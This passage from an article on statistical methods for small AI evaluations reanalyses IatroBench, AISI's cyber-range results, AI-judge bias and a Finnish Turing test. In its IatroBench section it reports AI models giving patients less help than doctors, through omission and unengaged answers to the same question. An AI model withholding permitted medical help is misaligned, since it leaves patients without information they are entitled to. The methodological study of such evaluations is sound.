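The last column applies to the *t interval*, the kind the hospital calculated. The matching t-test assumes that the gaps follow a bell curve, which nobody can check with four numbers. Because of that assumption, the test has no minimum p-value, and four raters with nearly identical gaps could produce an extremely small one. In the audiologist study, the four raters' gaps gave p = 0.03 with a t-test and p = 0.125 with a sign test, and the difference comes entirely from the bell-curve assumption.

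Stricter thresholds require more raters. An evaluator who compares three assistants in pairs and divides 0.05 by three needs p < 0.017, which takes at least seven unanimous raters in a sign test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, which takes at least nine.

If the smallest attainable p-value is above the significance threshold, the evaluators should not run the test. The result can only be "no significant difference", which readers may mistake for equality.

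The same arithmetic helps in reading published papers. If a paper ranks four models and reports p = 0.001 for the ranking, the sample size must be a count of something other than models, probably items or individual ratings. The p-value then applies to a claim about those units.

### A test case: IatroBench

In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) tested whether AI models withhold from patients medical information that they would give to doctors. He registered eight hypotheses before the main data collection. The published paper lists the test he registered for each hypothesis next to the one he ran, which makes the study unusually easy to check.

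The benchmark has 60 clinical scenarios, 44 of which form 22 pairs. In one version of one pair, a patient with ten days' supply of a sedative asks how to taper off it safely, and in the other version a psychiatrist asks on a patient's behalf. A judge scores each answer for *omission harm*, from 0 if it gives the user a workable way forward to 4 if it doesn't engage at all. The *gap* is the patient's score minus the doctor's, so a positive gap means the model helped the doctor more. The main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was also one of the six models under test.

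One hypothesis was that, across models, more safety training would correlate with a larger gap. Gringras used public information to rank the six models by how much safety training they appeared to have had. The registration excluded GPT-5.2 from this rank correlation test because its frequent blank outputs confounded the gap.

| Model | Registered rank (1 = least safety training) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
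| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | +0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2 | +0.37 |
| Mistral Large | 3 | +0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | +0.31 |
| GPT-5.2 (excluded) | 5 | −0.52 with blank outputs, +0.41 without |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | +0.65 |

The correlation over the remaining five models was 0.10, with a one-sided p-value of 0.475, because 57 of the 120 possible orders match the prediction at least this well. The test could have reached p < 0.05, but only if the models had fallen in the predicted order or in one of the four orders that differ from it by swapping two neighbours.

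Gringras also tested whether the correlation was close enough to zero to count as no relationship, and that test was not significant either. The interval for the correlation runs from −0.79 to 0.85. He correctly concludes that the data do not support the hypothesis, but it would be wrong to conclude that safety training has no effect on the gap.

The result also depends heavily on excluding GPT-5.2. Including it would change the correlation to −0.09 with its blank outputs or 0.49 without them. Neither is significant, since a correlation across six models must reach at least 0.83, but they would give readers different impressions. Because Gringras registered the exclusion, he can't have chosen it after seeing the final correlation. But the registration protects less than it might, because 540 of the 785 scores behind the main results came from a pilot run, and he had registered that he would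 not use pilot data.

For the other main hypotheses, the analysis differed from the registered one.

| Hypothesis | Registered | Run | Result as run | Result under the registered plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every model omits important help | Average the scores for each scenario, leave out blanks | Treat each response separately, score blanks as 4 | 6 of 6 models pass | 5 of 6 pass; GPT-5.2 has p = 0.08 |
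| Models help doctors more | A separate test for each model | The same, plus a test of the average over five models | Average gap +0.38, p = 0.003 | 3 of 5 models pass |
| More safety training, larger gap | Rank correlation without GPT-5.2 | The same | 0.10, p = 0.475 | The same |
| Two separate causes of omission | Compare the three most and three least safety-trained models | A description | Three patterns of response | No p-value published |

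In the first row, GPT-5.2's p-value rose from about 0.00003 to 0.08 under the registered plan. The analysis that gave the smaller p-value differed from the plan in two ways. It included 18 blank outputs, each rated 4, among the model's 125 scores, which raised the average omission harm from 0.64 to 1.13. It also counted repeated answers to the same scenario as separate observations, although they are likely to resemble each other.

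The p-value of 0.003 in the second row is for an average that was not in the registration. The test treats the 22 pairs as the sample and the five models as fixed, so it supports a claim about these five models on similar scenarios. The registered tests examined each model separately, and the results for Mistral and Gemini were not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the last row, Gringras was right to replace a test with a description. There are only 20 ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05. On the published gaps, leaving out GPT-5.2's blanks, the test would have given 0.20. He had already acknowledged in the registration that six models offered little statistical power, so he could have registered the description from the start.

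In another result, the p-value depends heavily on the unit of analysis. Gringras listed the actions that a good answer should include and marked the ones likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a taper schedule. The models gave patients less help than doctors mainly on these actions, where the shortfall was 11.4 percentage points larger than on other actions. The main text gives p < 0.0001 for this difference. The p-value is 0.0008 when the units are the 40 combinations of scenario pair and model, and 0.07 when they are the eight scenario pairs. The relevant count for a claim about other scenarios is eight, because all five models answered the same eight pairs.

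None of these p-values accounts for the choice of judge. When Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers, Opus's gap was only +0.06, while Llama 4's was +0.83. The average gap was still positive, at +0.22, but the correlation test's ranking would have been based on very different numbers.

### The dispute over error bars for whole populations

Miller recommends that evaluators report a standard error with every score. He assumes that a benchmark's questions are a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen *super-population* of questions, so the score estimates an underlying skill. In his formulas, the sample consists of questions, never raters or models.

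Berk and Freedman had rejected this kind of reasoning two decades earlier, writing that "hypothetical super-populations don't generate real statistics." Who is right depends on whether anyone can say what a second sample would look like. If a program generates questions from templates, or if the hospital draws messages at random from its patient inbox, another draw is possible and Miller is right. IatroBench is a harder case because one physician wrote its scenarios and kept those that triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during the pilots. Nobody else could draw more scenarios from that source. Gringras says his statistics apply only to this distribution, which he designed to create tension between safety and helpfulness.

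Part of Miller's argument doesn't need a super-population. Some of a score's variance comes from the model's variation between runs, and an error bar for that part is legitimate even if the benchmark contains every question of interest. In Miller's example, the model answers each question once, answers are marked right or wrong, and the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6, so two thirds of the total comes from the model's randomness.

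Abadie and colleagues defend error bars for whole populations on different grounds. Suppose a researcher has data on all fifty states and wants to know what a higher minimum wage does to earnings. She sees each state's earnings under the law it has, but never under the law it might have had. Half of the relevant outcomes are missing, so the causal effect is uncertain even though no state is. If chance decided which states got which law, the variance of the estimated effect would be

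*S*₁²/*n*₁ + *S*₀²/*n*₀ − *S*θ²/*n*

Here *n*₁ and *n*₀ are the numbers of states with and without the higher minimum wage, and *n* is their total. *S*₁² and *S*₀² measure how much earnings would vary between states under each law, and *S*θ² measures how much the effect itself varies. No term in the formula refers to a larger population of states.

This reasoning depends on random assignment, and developers do not assign amounts of safety training to models at random. It therefore can't justify a p-value for IatroBench's correlation across models. It does apply to anything the evaluators randomise themselves, such as which of two prompts a model receives on each trial.

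Amrhein and colleagues argue that generalisations from single studies are "rarely if ever warranted", because each study violates its assumptions in its own way. They would read p-values and intervals as descriptions of how the data relate to those assumptions. Morey (2023), in *There is no such thing as "statistical inference"*, agrees that researchers give these numbers too much importance, but denies that they are merely descriptive. He thinks they are useful for making scientists more sceptical of their own conclusions.

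### Raters, items and models

For raters, Berk and Freedman have the better argument. The population of doctors is real and large, so the hospital could have supported a population claim by drawing twenty names at random from its staff list, provided that most of those doctors agreed to take part. Its four volunteers don't support such a claim. If the hospital still wants to publish its interval, it should follow Amrhein and colleagues and present the interval as a description of how large the gap was relative to the doctors' disagreement. Many readers will still see "95%" and assume that the interval covers other doctors, so printing the four individual gaps is safer. Berk and Freedman recommend repeating a study instead of calculating what a repetition might show. The hospital could do this by predicting that four doctors at another site will also favor A, and then asking them.

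Miller's approach is the best default for items if the evaluators can describe how they would obtain more items and have enough independent ones, since his method relies on a large sample. For hand-written items, they can give an interval for run-to-run variation and report everything else descriptively.

The models in an evaluation are usually an apparent population or a convenience sample, and in either case a p-value across models is of little use. Listing each model's score with an interval for its items and trials tells readers more than a correlation across five or six models. An evaluator who wants to know whether safety training causes a model to withhold information would do better to train several copies of one model, with safety training assigned to some at random, and compare the results.

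## What can still be inferred from a small evaluation

An evaluation with few raters or few models cannot support most claims about raters or models in general. It can still support claims about a particular rater or model, because evaluators can test the same one many times and randomly assign the conditions of each trial. A p-value for such a claim can be valid even with a single subject.

### One taster and eight cups

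The classic example is in Ronald Fisher's *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956, first published in 1935). A lady claims she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter prepares four cups each way, presents all eight in random order, and asks her to sort them into two sets of four.

There are 70 ways to choose four cups out of eight, and only one is correct. If the lady can't taste the difference, she will sort every cup correctly with probability 1/70, or 0.014. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to get three right and one wrong in each set, so the probability of a result at least that good is 17/70, or 0.24. Only a perfect sort would be significant at the usual 5% level.

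This p-value depends only on how the experimenter chose which cups got milk first, not on assumptions about other tea drinkers or a bell curve. Fisher pointed out that the cups will always differ in other ways, such as temperature or the strength of the tea. Even if those differences make the lady certain to pick one particular set of four, that set has only a 1 in 70 chance of being right if the experimenter used dice to choose the milk-first cups. But if all the milk-first cups also contained sugar, she would group them together every time, and the chance of a perfect score would rise to 35 in 70.

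A hospital could test whether one of its four doctors can recognise two AI assistants, A and B, when their names are hidden. The staff would take eight patient questions, randomly assign four to A and the other four to B, and ask the doctor to sort the answers by assistant. A perfect sort would be evidence (p = 0.014) that this doctor can tell A from B, but not that the other three can. If the staff instead gave A the four shortest questions, a perfect sort might only show that the doctor had noticed the difference in the questions.

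Random assignment also works when the subject is a model. To test whether an added instruction makes assistant A more helpful, the staff could run six of twelve conversations, chosen at random, with the instruction. A doctor who doesn't know which six had it then picks the six best transcripts. Of the 924 ways to choose six from twelve, 37 include at least five of the correct six, so a doctor who gets five right gives p = 0.04. The conclusion covers assistant A on those twelve conversations, as that doctor judges them.

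Fisher described two other ways to make the tea experiment more sensitive. If a coin toss decides the treatment of each cup separately, eight cups have 256 possible arrangements, and a taster who makes one mistake still gets a p-value of 9/256, or 0.035. The experimenter can also repeat the original test. Two or more perfect scores in ten attempts would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, provided the experimenter counts all ten attempts. Fisher also warned that no single significant result establishes a phenomenon, since one-in-seventy events do happen. He wanted a procedure that rarely fails to give a significant result when repeated.

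### One subject and thousands of trials

Some branches of psychology routinely use *small-N designs*, in which researchers make many observations of a few participants and analyse each participant separately. Smith and Little (2018) defend these designs in *Small is beautiful*. They were responding to psychology's replication crisis, in which about two thirds of 100 attempts to repeat published studies failed, and to journals that had begun to reject studies with small samples as unreliable.

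Smith and Little's main evidence is historical. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and Gustav Fechner did most of the experiments behind his law of sensation on himself. Both laws have held up for more than a century. Vision science papers often report results from two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory, yet Smith and Little see no sign of a replication crisis in that field.

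A small-N design treats the individual as the unit of replication. For example, the experiments in *Urgency enforces stimulus-driven action across spatial and numerical cognitive control tasks* (2025) collected 5,940 trials from each participant, and some of the experiments had five participants. If all five show the same pattern, the researchers have one result and four replications, but no estimate of how common the pattern is among people in general. Smith and Little regard such estimates as a secondary goal.

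Smith and Little picked successes as their historical examples, and they do not claim that every early small-N study produced lasting knowledge. Vision science also has advantages that don't come from its sample sizes. It measures quantities such as contrast and duration on precise scales, and its observers tend to differ little from one another.

AI evaluations share only some of these advantages. Evaluators can give a model thousands of trials, each in a new conversation so earlier trials don't affect later ones. They can also record precisely whether a program ran or an attack succeeded. But a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 is a much weaker measurement than a contrast threshold, and there is no general reason to expect models from different developers to resemble each other as closely as human eyes do. Evaluators who use a small-N design should therefore report each model separately and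 say how many showed the pattern. The four p-values in the audiologist study were sound small-N results because each described one rater.

### Intervals for a success rate

In many trials, the model either completes the task or doesn't. If the runs are independent and each has the same probability of success, the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, and evaluators can calculate an interval for that probability without a normal approximation.

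For 3 successes in 10 runs, the 95% *Clopper–Pearson interval*, often called the exact interval, runs from 7% to 65%. The lower limit is the success rate at which 3 or more successes would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which 3 or fewer would have that probability. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever the rate and however few the runs.

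Observing zero events is weaker evidence of a low rate than it may seem. Suppose a model takes no dangerous action in 16 runs. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of 16 clean runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This equals 5% when *p* is about 17%, so 0 of 16 is compatible with a rate of up to about 17% (one-sided 95% bound). A bound below 1% requires 299 clean runs. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

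The bound of 17% requires 16 independent draws. If the evaluator ran four prompts four times each, and the model always behaved the same way on a given prompt, there were only four independent draws, and the bound rises to 53%. A published "0 of 16" should therefore come with the number of different prompts.

A *Bayesian interval* starts with a *prior*, a distribution that expresses how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 0 events in 16 runs, this prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 16%. Unlike a confidence interval, this is a direct statement about the rate, but it holds only for someone who accepts the prior. With a prior equivalent to having already seen eight earlier runs with no events, the bound falls to 11%. Readers can't judge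 either figure unless the report states the prior.

This table compares four two-sided 95% intervals, which is why the exact limit for 0 of 16 is 21% and not 17%.

| Method | 0 of 16 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (rate ± 1.96 standard errors) | 0–0% | 2–58% | 30–90% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0–21% | 7–65% | 26–88% |
| Wilson | 0–19% | 11–60% | 31–83% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0–20% | 11–61% | 31–83% |

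The ordinary confidence interval uses a standard error calculated from the observed rate, so it has zero width when every run has the same outcome. The *Wilson interval* avoids this by calculating a separate standard error for each candidate rate and keeping the candidates that lie within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate.

### How often ordinary intervals miss

The ordinary interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how badly this approximation fails with few observations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 evaluations for each, at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

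Ordinary intervals were too narrow at every evaluation size. Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which resamples the observed answers many times to see how much the average varies, were also too narrow. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at all sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

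The failures are worst for models that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. A model with a true accuracy of 90% has a 35% chance of answering all ten questions correctly, which produces an ordinary interval of 100–100%. At that accuracy, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 65% of the time. If an error bar in a published chart has zero length or extends past 100%, the evaluators used the ordinary method where it doesn't work. Bowyer and colleagues found both faults when they applied the method to real results on a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions.

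The main simulations favored the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method uses as its prior. With other distributions, Bayesian coverage got worse in some cases but generally stayed at least as good as that of ordinary intervals.

When questions came in related groups, all the standard intervals had the wrong coverage in small samples, including Wilson's and the CLT interval corrected for grouping. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage, though the data were simulated from that same model. A better formula for a single proportion is therefore not enough for a small evaluation with grouped questions.

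### Three of ten and six of ten

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a *cyber range* that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished it in 6 of 10 attempts.

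Some conclusions need no statistics. A single success shows that a model can finish the range, which no earlier model had done. For a safety evaluation, this may be the most important result.

The success rates are much less certain. The exact 95% intervals are 7–65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26–88% for the newer one. The overlap between these intervals doesn't establish whether the rates differ, so comparing them requires a separate test.

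*Fisher's exact test* uses the same reasoning as the tea tasting. The two checkpoints had 9 successes in 20 runs combined. If both had the same success rate, every way of distributing those 9 successes among the 20 runs would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 6 and 3 would occur 37% of the time (p = 0.37). With ten runs each and 3 successes for the older checkpoint, the newer one would have needed 9 successes to reach p < 0.05. With thirty runs each, the observed proportions would have reached that threshold (18 against 9 gives p = 0.04).

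A Bayesian analysis of the same runs seems more favorable to the newer checkpoint. With a uniform prior on each checkpoint's success rate, there is a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint's rate is higher. The results differ partly because p = 0.37 counts uneven splits in both directions, and partly because the exact test is conservative in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues cite a proof that the test corresponds to a Bayesian analysis with priors weighted heavily against the observed difference. With those priors, the probability falls to 82%. The newer checkpoint is probably better at this range, but ten runs per checkpoint are too few to be confident.

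Even a hundred runs of each checkpoint and a tiny p-value would support a claim about only this one range, because all the runs are trials of a single item. AISI has a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier checkpoint could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts. That result points in the same direction, but two ranges are too few to support a claim about networks in general. For this reason, AISI leaves the ranges out of its estimates of how fast cyber capability is growing.

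The rates also depend on the test conditions. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and performance was still improving at that limit. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access, but says it can't be sure about well-defended ones. The conclusion about weakly defended networks goes beyond the single network the model took over. It relies on a reasonable expert judgement about how typical that network is, which the ten attempts can't confirm.

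The newer post adds that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change estimates of what frontier systems can do. The first completion of Cooling Tower supports this better than the rise from 3 to 6 completed runs on The Last Ones. A careful report of that rise would read: "The newer checkpoint finished 6 of 10 runs on The Last Ones (95% interval 26–88%), and the earlier one finished 3 of 10 (7–65%). These runs do not establish that the success rate rose."

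### Methods for 15 to 100 items

Evaluations with more than one item usually compare several targets on the same items. Arawjo built evalstats, a free software package that automatically chooses statistical methods for such comparisons. He selected the methods by simulating evaluations with 15 to 100 items and checking which intervals and tests maintained their nominal error rates.

| Scores | Interval for one target's average | Interval for a difference on the same items | p-value for the difference |
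|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price | McNemar mid-p |
| Continuous, with fixed limits | Logit-t | Logit-t | Wilcoxon signed-rank |
| Ratings such as 1 to 5 | Logit-t | Bayesian | Wilcoxon signed-rank |

The Bonett–Price interval and the McNemar test use the items on which one target succeeds and the other fails. Logit-t is a version of the t interval for scores with fixed limits. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size instead of assuming they follow a bell curve. Arawjo agrees with Bowyer and colleagues that evaluators should avoid bootstrap intervals in small samples, but disagrees with them about right-or-wrong scores on shared items, where Bonett–Price had better worst-case coverage than their Bayesian method.

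One of Arawjo's demonstrations shows that 20 items can support few reliable conclusions. A small model sorted 120 customer-support tickets into categories under eight prompts. Arawjo then drew 20 tickets at random, thousands of times, and compared the conclusions with the results on all 120. Picking the prompt with the highest score gave a suboptimal choice 43% of the time. Eight prompts make 28 pairs, and even after correcting for that many comparisons, at least one of the 28 bootstrap intervals was wrong in about 90% of draws. With evalstats, this happened in 0.6% of draws.

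The drawback of this reliability was that evalstats could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of the draws of 20 tickets. With 80 tickets the figure was 97%, which is probably optimistic because draws of 80 from a pool of 120 largely repeat the same tickets.

Arawjo set evalstats to report nothing for fewer than 15 items, partly because false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing the ability to detect real differences. The rule is sensible for software that chooses a method automatically, but it isn't a mathematical limit. The exact intervals for AISI's ten runs and the tea taster's p-value from eight cups are both valid, although each uses fewer than 15 observations.

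### Human labels correct an AI judge but do not add raters

When human raters are scarce, evaluators often have a language model score the outputs and check its scores against a small human sample. If agreement is high, they run their tests on the model's scores. Arawjo uses real data to show how this can go wrong.

One study used 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored all of them, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The study then averaged the scores of six AI judges. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, the judges' agreement with the human raters was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call "substantial agreement". Yet the AI scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002).

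The judges scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 points too low. With hundreds of essays, the test could detect these small biases but could not distinguish them from real differences in quality.

Better agreement doesn't necessarily reduce this danger. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point ratings and biased judges, false positives were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because any remaining bias is easier to detect when a judge has little random error. Readers therefore have reason to be wary of a paper that reports high agreement and then calculates p-values directly from the AI scores.

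The solution in evalstats is *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human sample to estimate the judge's bias. In its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the items with both

Suppose an AI judge gives 1,000 of the hospital's transcripts an average score of 4.2. Two doctors score a random 50 of them and give an average of 4.0, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 4.3. The corrected average is 4.2 − 0.3 = 3.9. The interval around 3.9 also allows for the uncertainty in the 0.3, which simply subtracting the bias would ignore. On the essays, the corrected test gave p = 0.31. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different human samples, the test gave a false positive in 5.0% of them, as expected at the 5% level.

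The method works only if the evaluators choose the human-scored items at random and have not used them to adjust the judge. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition. The benefit depends on *ρ*, the correlation between human and AI scores. If people score *n* of *N* items, the result is about as precise as if they had scored

*n* / (1 − *ρ*² × (1 − *n*/*N*))

If humans score 30 of 300 items and *ρ*² = 0.4, the effective number is 47. He considers the judge not worth using when *ρ*² is below 0.2.

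Those 17 extra items only add scores from the same people. If two doctors supply the human scores, the corrected average estimates the average score those two doctors would have given all the transcripts. The extra items help little with a claim about doctors in general. Under the earlier variance formula, with two doctors and the same variances as before, raising the number of items from 30 to 47 reduces the standard error from 0.39 to 0.38, and no number of items can bring it below 0.35. Arawjo leaves a formal extension to multiple raters for future work.

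AISI's *LLM judges on trial* describes an alternative, which is to use a single Bayesian regression both to answer the main question and to estimate the effect of using an AI grader instead of a human one. The model can include a separate term for each human grader, but with only two of them, the estimate of how much graders differ in general would come mostly from the prior. With either method, the hospital would still have only two raters, so it should word its result as being about them: "We estimate that these two doctors would have given the 1,000 transcripts an average of 3.9."

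## Choose a threshold and work out how often it errs

The hospital can buy only one assistant, so its staff need a threshold for turning scores into a yes or a no. They should be able to explain why they chose that threshold, and they can calculate before the first trial how often it will lead to the wrong decision.

### Grounds for a threshold

The lowest threshold in common use is chance, the score that guessing would produce. It requires no human comparison group and no decision about what score is good enough, and a system that clearly beats it has some ability. But it is a low bar for an assistant that will advise patients, and it can be higher than it looks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a set of machine-written summaries that people scored from 1 to 5 for consistency. Because 89% of the human scores were 5, a judge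 that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would be right 89% of the time, rather than the 20% that a five-point scale might suggest.

A human baseline, the score that people get on the same task, is more useful when the task is hard or people dispute the right answer. In a photo-sorting dataset analysed in *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), the average person was right 94% of the time, so a threshold of 99% would hold an AI to a stricter standard than the average person meets. The weakness of a human baseline is that it depends on which people the evaluators pick. In simulations by Calderon and colleagues, AI judges passed more easily when the human annotators were unreliable, so the researchers warn against recruiting weak annotators.

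Evaluators can also base the threshold on the smallest difference that matters, as the hospital's staff did when they decided that a lead of 0.25 points would justify buying assistant A. This ground is more closely tied to the decision than any of the others. But it depends on judgement, so people with a stake in the result can set the threshold to favour the result they want unless they have to give their reasons.

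The cost of each kind of error determines how sure the evaluators need to be. Suppose that approving a bad assistant would do nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Approval is then worthwhile only if the probability that the assistant is good exceeds

cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong rejection) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 90%

The calculation is simple, but few evaluators can put numbers on these costs, and the probability depends on a prior.

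Finally, evaluators can use a conventional threshold. They can't adjust it to suit their own results, and readers can compare studies that use the same one. However, whoever set it knew nothing about the decision at hand.

For most decisions, the threshold should be the smallest difference that matters, and the strength of evidence required should depend on the consequences of error. Comparing the result with chance and human performance helps readers interpret it. Convention is a reasonable fallback when nobody can defend a better choice.

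### How often "8 of 10" is wrong

Suppose the hospital approves an assistant if it handles at least 8 of 10 test conversations correctly. If the trials are independent and the assistant's true success rate is *p*, the probability that it passes is

45*p*⁸(1 − *p*)² + 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰

The three terms give the probabilities of 8, 9 and 10 successes. The 45 is the number of ways to place two failures among ten trials, and the 10 is the number of ways to place one. The table compares this rule with two longer tests that have the same 80% pass mark.

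| True success rate | Passes "at least 8 of 10" | Passes "at least 16 of 20" | Passes "at least 40 of 50" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 80% | 68% | 63% | 58% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% | 99% |

With ten trials, a system that is right only 60% of the time passes about one time in six, and a system that is right 90% of the time fails 7% of the time. More trials reduce both errors, but a system whose true rate equals the pass mark still passes a little more than half the time at any of these sizes. Evaluators should therefore choose two rates, one at which a system should almost always pass and one at which it should almost always fail. The gap between these rates determines how many trials they need.

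The share of passes that are mistakes depends on which systems people submit as well as on these error rates. If half the candidates have a true rate of 60% and half have 90%, about 15% of those that pass "8 of 10" are the weaker systems. If nine in ten candidates are weak, the share rises to 62%.

The same arithmetic applies to votes. Suppose a system passes if at least 3 of 4 raters find it acceptable. Raters who answer at random produce 16 equally likely combinations of votes, and 5 of them contain three or four approvals, so the system passes 31% of the time. If the evaluators test three systems this way, at least one passes 68% of the time. Requiring all four approvals reduces the 31% to 6%, but it also fails more good systems. If each rater recognises a good system 80% of the time, it passes 82% of the time when three approvals are enough and 41% when all four are required.

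This calculation assumes that raters err independently. Four raters who always make the same random choice are equivalent to one rater, so they pass the system half the time. Four copies of one language model could come close to this.

For average scores, evaluators need an estimate of how much raters disagree. The hospital's standard error for the gap between A and B was 0.13 points. If doctors in general saw no difference, four randomly chosen ones would produce a lead of 0.25 or more for A about 3% of the time. But the 0.13 comes from only four doctors, and if doctors in general disagree twice as much as these four did, the error rate rises to 17%.

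### Ruling a capability in or out

A threshold meant to show that a system can do something has to be high enough to keep weak systems from passing. A threshold meant to show that a system can't do it has to be low enough that a capable system would rarely score below it.

A single threshold can seldom both rule in a high success rate and rule it out. With ten trials, 9 or more successes rule in a success rate above 60%, because a system at 60% does that well only 5% of the time. Five or fewer successes rule out a rate of 80% or higher, because a system at 80% does that badly only 3% of the time. Scores of 6, 7 and 8 support neither conclusion, so the verdict is "unsettled".

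The rule-out rate should be much lower for dangerous capabilities. By the earlier calculation for runs with no dangerous actions, a safety team needs to see a model fail 14 cyberattack attempts in a row to rule out a success rate of 20% or more. The result applies only to the conditions of the test, such as the token limit in AISI's cyber ranges.

A common error in published reports is to use a rule-in threshold to rule a capability out. Evaluators are justified in writing "the model scored below our 80% threshold and therefore lacks this capability" only if they have worked out how often a capable model would score that low.

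### The Finnish Turing test

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 but did not set a numerical pass mark. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) describes two that later researchers adopted. A machine passes under one convention if no more than about two thirds of judges identify it, and under a newer rule if the judges' accuracy is not significantly above 50%.

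The two rules can conflict. In an online game with over 1.5 million participants, 62% of the people who talked to an AI identified it correctly. The AI passes under the two-thirds convention, but with that many players it clearly fails under the newer rule.

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, applied a rule of the newer kind to a test in Finnish. Each of 36 participants put at least three written questions to another participant and to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2, saw both answers side by side, and finally decided which respondent was human. If a judge's confidence was at the lowest of four levels, the answer counted as undecided. The researchers summarised the final decisions with the identification ratio:

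(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

A ratio of 1 means that every judge was right, and 0 is the level expected by chance. Seventeen judges were correct, 16 were incorrect and 3 were undecided, so the ratio was (17 − 16)/36, or 0.03. Under the preregistered plan, the model would pass if this ratio did not differ significantly from zero. The p-value was 0.87, so the model passed.

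The 36 decisions are compatible with pure guessing, and also with judges who spot the machine two times out of three. Each judge scores 1, 0 or −1, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is therefore 0.16, and the 95% interval for the mean score runs from −0.30 to 0.36. If undecided judges count as half right, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 35% to 68%.

More seriously, this rule makes it easier for a model to pass when there are fewer judges. If 10 judges all give definite answers and 8 are correct, the t-test that the researchers used gives a p-value of 0.051, so the model would pass. It would fail only if 9 or more judges were correct. The next table gives the equivalent figures for larger groups, again assuming definite answers.

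| Judges | Correct answers needed for the model to fail | Model passes if judges are right 60% of the time | Model passes if judges are right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 95% | 85% |
| 36 | 24 | 74% | 26% |
| 100 | 60 | 46% | 1% |

An evaluator who wanted the model to pass could recruit fewer judges. A sign test with five judges can't reach p < 0.05, so the model could not fail. Segersven and Henttonen had no such motive, since they had predicted that the judges would beat chance and the model would fail. But their rule still counted an imprecise result as a success for the model.

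Rahimov and colleagues describe a test with only ten sessions, in which 9 of 10 judges correctly identified ChatGPT-4. That is good evidence that those judges did better than guessing (two-sided p = 0.02), and Rahimov and colleagues are too cautious on this point when they call the sample too small for a definitive conclusion. However, the exact 95% interval for the judges' accuracy runs from 55% to almost 100%. If one more judge had been wrong, the same model would have passed under the Finnish rule.

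### Equivalence margins

Evaluators can keep small samples from making a pass easier by setting an equivalence margin, the largest difference they agree in advance to treat as no difference. The model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. Small samples give wide intervals, which make passing harder. Evaluators usually use a 90% interval, which is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

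Suppose the margin for the identification ratio is 0.2 in either direction, so that judges who are right between 40% and 60% of the time count as guessing. The 90% interval for the Finnish test runs from −0.25 to 0.30, which extends beyond the margin at both ends, so the verdict would be "unsettled". Ten judges who split five to five would give an interval from −0.61 to 0.61, which is far too wide to pass. If judges can't distinguish a model from a person, the evaluators would need about 200 judges to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

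Whether the published verdict is justified depends on the margin. The two-thirds convention corresponds to a ratio of 0.33, and the Finnish interval fits between −0.33 and 0.33, so the verdict would have been justified with that margin. But the researchers did not set a margin, and anyone who considers 65% accuracy a real ability to detect the machine would reject one that wide.

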